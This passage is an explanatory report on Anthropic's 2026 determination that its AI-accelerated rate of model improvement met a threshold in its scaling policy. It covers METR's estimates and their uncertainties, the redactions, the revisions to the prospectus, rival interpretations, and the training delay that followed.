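The August report also disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic planned to use only internally. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on the capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic deliberately gave Model 2 few general skills because it had a narrower purpose. If so, a company could build models that specialise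 in research and strengthen the feedback loop while the index hardly moved, and the threshold could miss this because it refers to progress in overall capabilities.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR carried out its interviews and analysed Anthropic's internal data with a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

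METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the scores Anthropic supplied. It also learned when each of them had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as released models, which outsiders can't do.

METR fitted one trend to the index scores before October 2025 and another to the scores after it. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index, which matter at least as much. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Such assumptions can stretch or compress the top of the scale, where all the recent models are. Most of the alternatives fitted the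 data about equally well, so the data can't show which is right.

The ratio also depends on when the faster trend is assumed to have begun. In April, Anthropic estimated a ratio of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, but 4.28 if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later pace look faster. Its policy partly addresses this by requiring the pace to double the fastest earlier rate measured over at least three generations of models. METR's baseline was the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, so if Anthropic progressed faster than average during a qualifying part of it, the ratio that counts for the threshold is lower than 1.9.

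Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. This judgement also drew on non-public evidence.

### Why the estimate can fall to 1.4

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations with opposite implications for the threshold.

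The index may have scored Anthropic's 2025 models too low. If so, the company started from a higher level and has gained less since then, so the figure of 1.9 would be too high and Anthropic would be well short of a doubling.

Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. Scores would then overstate what the competitors' models can do, and a trend that included those models would be a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress. In this case, 1.4 would be too low.

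Private tests that no developer could have trained for would help settle the question. If Anthropic's models did better against competitors on these tests than on public benchmarks, the second figure would deserve less weight.

### How much of the acceleration METR credits to AI

METR's estimate that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration applies to October 2026. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, though it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. The estimate was subjective, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share.

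If the 80% figure is right, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, and other factors would account for the rest of the increase. That would fall some way short of a threshold requiring AI alone to double the pace, but Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of a doubling.

The interviews suggest how AI might have had this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the largest factor. Staff mostly described AI helping people with research, although they also saw early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

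### What readers can't check

Because Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence, readers can examine little more than the slope of the index and the choices behind it. They can't examine METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, or the forecasts METR saw for future models.

The redactions also conceal at least one proposed explanation other than AI. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that one Anthropic researcher had told METR they favoured an interpretation involving a factor other than AI. The published version doesn't name that factor, so outside critics can't test this explanation either.

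Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the company's usual grounds of commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping competitors. METR recorded these reasons without endorsing them and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could get the full evidence to legislators without giving it to competitors.

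### Three versions of the filing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. A US company that does this must file a prospectus, a document informing investors of its business and risks. Anthropic filed one on 26 October and amended it twice in the next fifteen days. Zinner compares the three versions.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
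| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That assessment is compatible with the determination, because a trend can be on course for a doubling even if no single model is responsible for one.

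The admission of 2 November is unusually direct evidence about lead time. Anthropic had all of its own data and still recognised an earlier acceleration only in hindsight. It said in the filing that much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators. The research behind a model is over by the time anyone can plot the model's score, and one score is not enough to show that a trend has changed.

Acting on expectations is a sensible answer to this problem, but it makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how large an acceleration it expected from them, or when. If progress slows in 2027, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong or referred to a later date.

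Forecasts of this kind have also been too low. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa used to convert research work into progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. A company that waited for informed outsiders to expect a doubling would therefore probably have waited too long.

Investors learned of the determination from a paragraph in a long legal document. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

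### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

On 6 November, four days before the determination, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and had seen only its public version. Cotra compared METR's findings with the two main conditions in Anthropic's policy. Progress had been about twice as fast as before, and AI was probably the main reason it still was.

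Whether this is right depends on how one reads "observe or expect". The table collects the central estimates of the acceleration.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| One indicator in the confidential August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's models, including recent unreleased ones (METR) | 1.9 |
| The estimate in an earlier Anthropic system card, before METR added those models | 1.7 |
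| A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a faster trend (dprkay) | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Models from all developers (METR) | 1.4 |

None of them reaches 2. If Anthropic had needed to observe a doubling, it could reasonably have said in November that it was still below the threshold. If 1.9 is the middle of the plausible range, METR's interval, which covers only errors in the scores, leaves roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio was above 2. But the policy also allows the company to act on an expected doubling, and with the pace at 1.9 and stronger models on the way, arguing against expecting one would have been hard. Cotra's conclusion is therefore well supported as a reading of the policy, but less so as a claim about what anyone had measured.

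The same reasoning suggests that Anthropic could have made its determination in August, because its private estimate then was as close to 2 as METR's was in November. The company became convinced between those months, but not because of a higher number in any of the published measurements.

The most serious objection to crediting AI with Anthropic's acceleration is that OpenAI had a similar one earlier. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that the industry's acceleration of 2024 was really OpenAI's. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not change. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible even in the public index. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because they were not good enough in 2024. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale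 reinforcement learning a year later.

This explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration well, and both METR and Anthropic accept that factors other than AI mattered then. The dispute is over what has kept the pace high since. METR credits AI, for reasons that Anthropic redacted. But according to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's pace also stayed high after its break, without much help from AI agents. A sustained fast pace is therefore not, by itself, evidence of automation.

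Nostalgebraist's argument might also help explain the figure of 1.4. A baseline that includes OpenAI's models is steeper because it includes OpenAI's acceleration, so the pace since October 2025 looks less exceptional by comparison. If Anthropic was only catching up, its pace should settle near the one OpenAI reached earlier. If AI is driving progress, progress in the whole industry's leading models should accelerate a second time. Claude Fable 5.2's score in November was well above Epoch's earlier trend, as one would expect if AI were driving progress, but it is only one model.

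dprkay accepts more of METR's account. Using Claude to redraw METR's chart, dprkay fitted a jump at Mythos Preview and a change of slope after it. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if it began ten weeks later, to allow researchers time to learn to use the model. METR had ruled out a jump with no change of slope, but this combination matches its data quite well. dprkay's own guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. dprkay also warns that the scores have large errors, and that the apparent pattern could be noise that happens to fit what people already expected.

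Anthropic's policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Cotra thinks this could happen very quickly. If AI research keeps speeding up as models improve, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Davidson separates two claims that this extrapolation combines. Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence for the first, that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than Davidson had thought, because AI is already better at it and is improving faster. Davidson considers them only moderate evidence for the second, that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute, which "could go either way". The policy's condition is easier to satisfy if it requires only that progress get somewhat faster from here, since Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times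 as fast even if it doesn't keep accelerating after that.

### What the threshold required

Anthropic's policy required very little of the company once it met the threshold. The main new duty was to seek outside review of any risk report whose public version leaves out important information. Anthropic had done this voluntarily once before the determination, when METR reviewed the August report under a separate arrangement.

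Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of its AI development. It has a clear reason to, since it warned investors that as it uses AI to speed up its work, it could lose sight of some processes in ways that make them difficult for people to understand and control. But under the policy, the determination does not trigger a deadline for having the logs in place.

The policy's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis applies to decisions about a particular model in internal use. Anthropic's 10 November determination was about the company's rate of progress, so it also did not clearly start that deadline. The company wrote that it was evaluating the implications and that further reports would follow.

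As of 2 December, Anthropic had not changed the threshold after declaring it met, and still listed the July version of its policy as current. In August, Mowshowitz had predicted that if a leading company's model technically crossed a risk threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Three weeks is a short test of that prediction, but Anthropic could also have changed the wording before the declaration and did not.

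### The delay announced on 30 November

Twenty days after the determination, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several restrictions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research would continue. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

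The company measured an acceleration, declared a threshold met and then slowed down, but the policy required none of the measures it took to slow down. The slowdown therefore does not by itself show that the threshold worked. The table separates these measures from the effects of the threshold itself.

| Event | Did the threshold require it? | Connection with automated research |
|---|---|---|
| METR's work at Anthropic, August to October | No, and it came first | It produced the main public evidence |
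| The statement of 10 November | It could not exist without a written threshold | Direct |
| Outside review of future risk reports | Yes, if the public version omits important information | Direct |
| The six-week training delay | No | Indirect, through security and alignment |
| The pause on general releases | No | Little, because it concerns misuse by customers |
| The 14-day wait | No | Direct, because it slows the feedback loop |

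The determination may still have influenced the delay. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that he understood the prospectus to mean Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own. People inside the company could have used the threshold to argue for the delay. They could also have cited METR's findings, public calls for a slowdown, or security work that was behind schedule. Amodei's stated reasons are consistent with all of these explanations.

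The 14-day wait is the measure most likely to be a response to the acceleration, because it targets the use of new models in research. But if time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by only about 9% in 14 days, so the AI used in research during each wait is only slightly weaker than the newest model.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about one day for every seventeen days of delay. Much of the difference probably comes from research that continues during the delay. Anthropic can keep testing ideas in small experiments and use the results in January, so the model it trains then will be better than the one it would have trained in November.

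A full six-week halt in progress would have left time horizons about 23% shorter at its end than they would have been without it. A postponement of two or three days leaves them less than 2% shorter, a difference far too small for any existing test to detect. The estimate covers only timing, however. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve its security and alignment before training the next model, and six extra weeks of that work could matter even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise.
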